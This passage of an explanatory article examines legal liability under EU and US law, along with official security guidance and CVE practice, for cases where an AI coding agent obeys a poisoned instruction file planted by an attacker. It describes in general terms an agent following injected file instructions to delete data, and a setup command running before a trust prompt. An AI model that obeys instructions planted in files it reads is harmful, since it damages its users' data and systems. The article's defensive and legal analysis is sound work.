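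The vendor could not reduce its liability to the developer merely because an attacker wrote the file. It could seek a reduction if the developer was also at fault, for example by ignoring a specific warning or switching off the sandbox. Whether accepting a generic trust prompt counts as fault is untested.

The developer must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor does not disclose it or has broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could support this presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the developer has shown to be likely. Proof may be hard here because the same agent may not repeat the deletion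 when someone runs the file again.

A claim against the person who wrote the rules file faces another obstacle, because the directive treats software as a product but not information, such as the content of digital files or mere source code. A rules file is text that people can read, but it also directs a machine, and courts have not decided whether it counts as software or information. Even if it counted as software, the exemption for non-commercial open-source work would protect most people who share rules for free. Someone who deliberately poisoned the file could still face criminal charges or an ordinary claim for damages.

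### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of either EU law. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress has not enacted it. Someone who lost data would have to rely on contract law, state tort law (the rules on compensation for wrongful harm) or consumer protection law.

Courts generally enforce online terms if the user had clear notice of them and agreed, so the vendor's first defence would be the limits on liability in its terms. California law, which governs OpenAI's individual terms and Anthropic's business terms for most countries outside Europe, does not allow all such limits. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another's person or property. But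 a vendor that failed to anticipate an attack has not wilfully injured anyone, so the ruling would help few victims of a poisoned file.

Tort claims have their own difficulties. Many states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property and whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a very different harm, but it shows that an AI company can't assume its software falls outside product liability law.

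A closer comparison is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the faulty security update that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims that included gross negligence, even though the companies had a contract. A victim of a poisoned file might bring similar claims if a vendor had ignored repeated reports of an easily fixed danger, but would have to show much more than a poorly worded prompt.

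No US court appears to have ruled on who pays when a coding agent follows a poisoned instruction file. A ruling may be slow to come because OpenAI's individual terms and Anthropic's business terms send most disputes to private arbitration, which usually sets no precedent. Individuals can opt out of arbitration under OpenAI's terms within 30 days of creating an account.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test bears on who should check configuration files. Consumers can't reasonably avoid an instruction they can't see, but a vendor could argue that they can avoid a readable one by opening the file. The FTC could also treat a vendor's false promise about its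 sandbox as deceptive.

The FTC has made demands of companies that use vulnerable software as well as those that make it. In January 2022, after a serious flaw was discovered in the widely used Log4j library, it warned that it would pursue companies that failed to protect consumers' data from known vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, an employer that left an outdated agent on its machines could be at fault even if the vendor made the original mistake. The FTC does not appear to have issued a comparable warning about instruction files.

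Code hosts and registries have strong protection under US law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It would probably defeat many claims that GitHub should have found a poisoned file in a user's repository. It is less likely to protect a tool vendor from claims about the design of its own agent.

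### What official and industry guidance expects

Government agencies place the main duty on software makers. In *Secure by Design* guidance first published in 2023, the US cyber agency CISA and its partners in other countries ask manufacturers to "take ownership of customer security outcomes" and to make products safe without extra configuration. Applied to coding agents, the guidance supports Adversa AI's view that users should not have to find and change dangerous settings, but it does not specify which settings a project may supply.

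The UK government's voluntary AI cyber security code of practice, published in January 2025, became the basis for a standard from the European body ETSI. Under the code, most duties fall to developers, who build AI systems, and system operators, the organisations that deploy them. Both should give end-users clear guidance. A company that gives its programmers a coding agent would normally be a system operator, with its own duty to manage the risks, and the programmers would be end-users.

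In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can prevent attacks on a well-built database. It advised system designers to assume that a model can be confused and to use conventional software to limit what it can do. A vendor that relies on the model alone to resist prompt injection does not follow this advice, and neither does a company that gives an agent broad credentials because the vendor reports a low attack success rate.

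The 2024 guidance on secure AI development (SP 800-218A) from NIST, the US standards agency, divides responsibility along the supply chain, with separate recommendations for those who produce models, build systems with them, or acquire those systems. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. At that point NIST was still gathering evidence and had not set a rule for shared configuration files.

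OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It covers attacks that redirect an agent's goals and compromised third-party components, including tools and prompts. OWASP asks those who build and deploy agents, which for a coding agent means the vendor and the employer, to check where components come from and to limit the agent's privileges.

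The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) leans more towards holding the user responsible. Its 2025 guide to instructions for AI code assistants says developers remain responsible for the code and any harm it causes. It also provides security advice for developers to paste into their own instruction files, although attackers exploit the same habit of copying trusted text.

The guidance is more consistent than the public argument between vendors and researchers suggests. Vendors should provide safe defaults and limit the damage from failures, organisations should control what they deploy, and developers should review code. The guidance doesn't specify who must read an ordinary AGENTS.md file before an agent does.

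### What a CVE number decides

A CVE number lets a vendor's patch, a scanner's warning and a news report refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign the numbers, and many large vendors assign them for their own products. Under the program's rules, a vulnerability can be a weakness that someone can exploit or behaviour that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. The assigning organisation therefore has to judge what the product was supposed to prevent.

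A vendor's definition of its security boundary therefore affects whether it assigns a CVE number. Under Anthropic's definition, for example, the company has no reason to assign one when a program starts after the user has accepted the trust prompt. A researcher can appeal a refusal to a higher level of the CVE Program.

A CVE number does not establish negligence, a legal defect or anyone's right to compensation. The severity score often published with it describes how bad the technical effects could be, and even careful companies produce severe flaws. A court can also find a product defective when the flaw has no CVE number, even if the maker calls the behaviour intended.

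The record can still help to establish when the vendor and its customers could have known about a flaw. Once a fix is available, this evidence can count against a customer who failed to install it. US federal courts do not accept a later safety measure as proof of negligence or a defect, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. They may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the vendor denies this.

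A missing vulnerability number also affects employers, many of whom use software that compares installed programs with lists of known vulnerabilities. Those lists would have had no entry for the Cursor setup command that ran before the trust prompt, because Cursor published no advisory.
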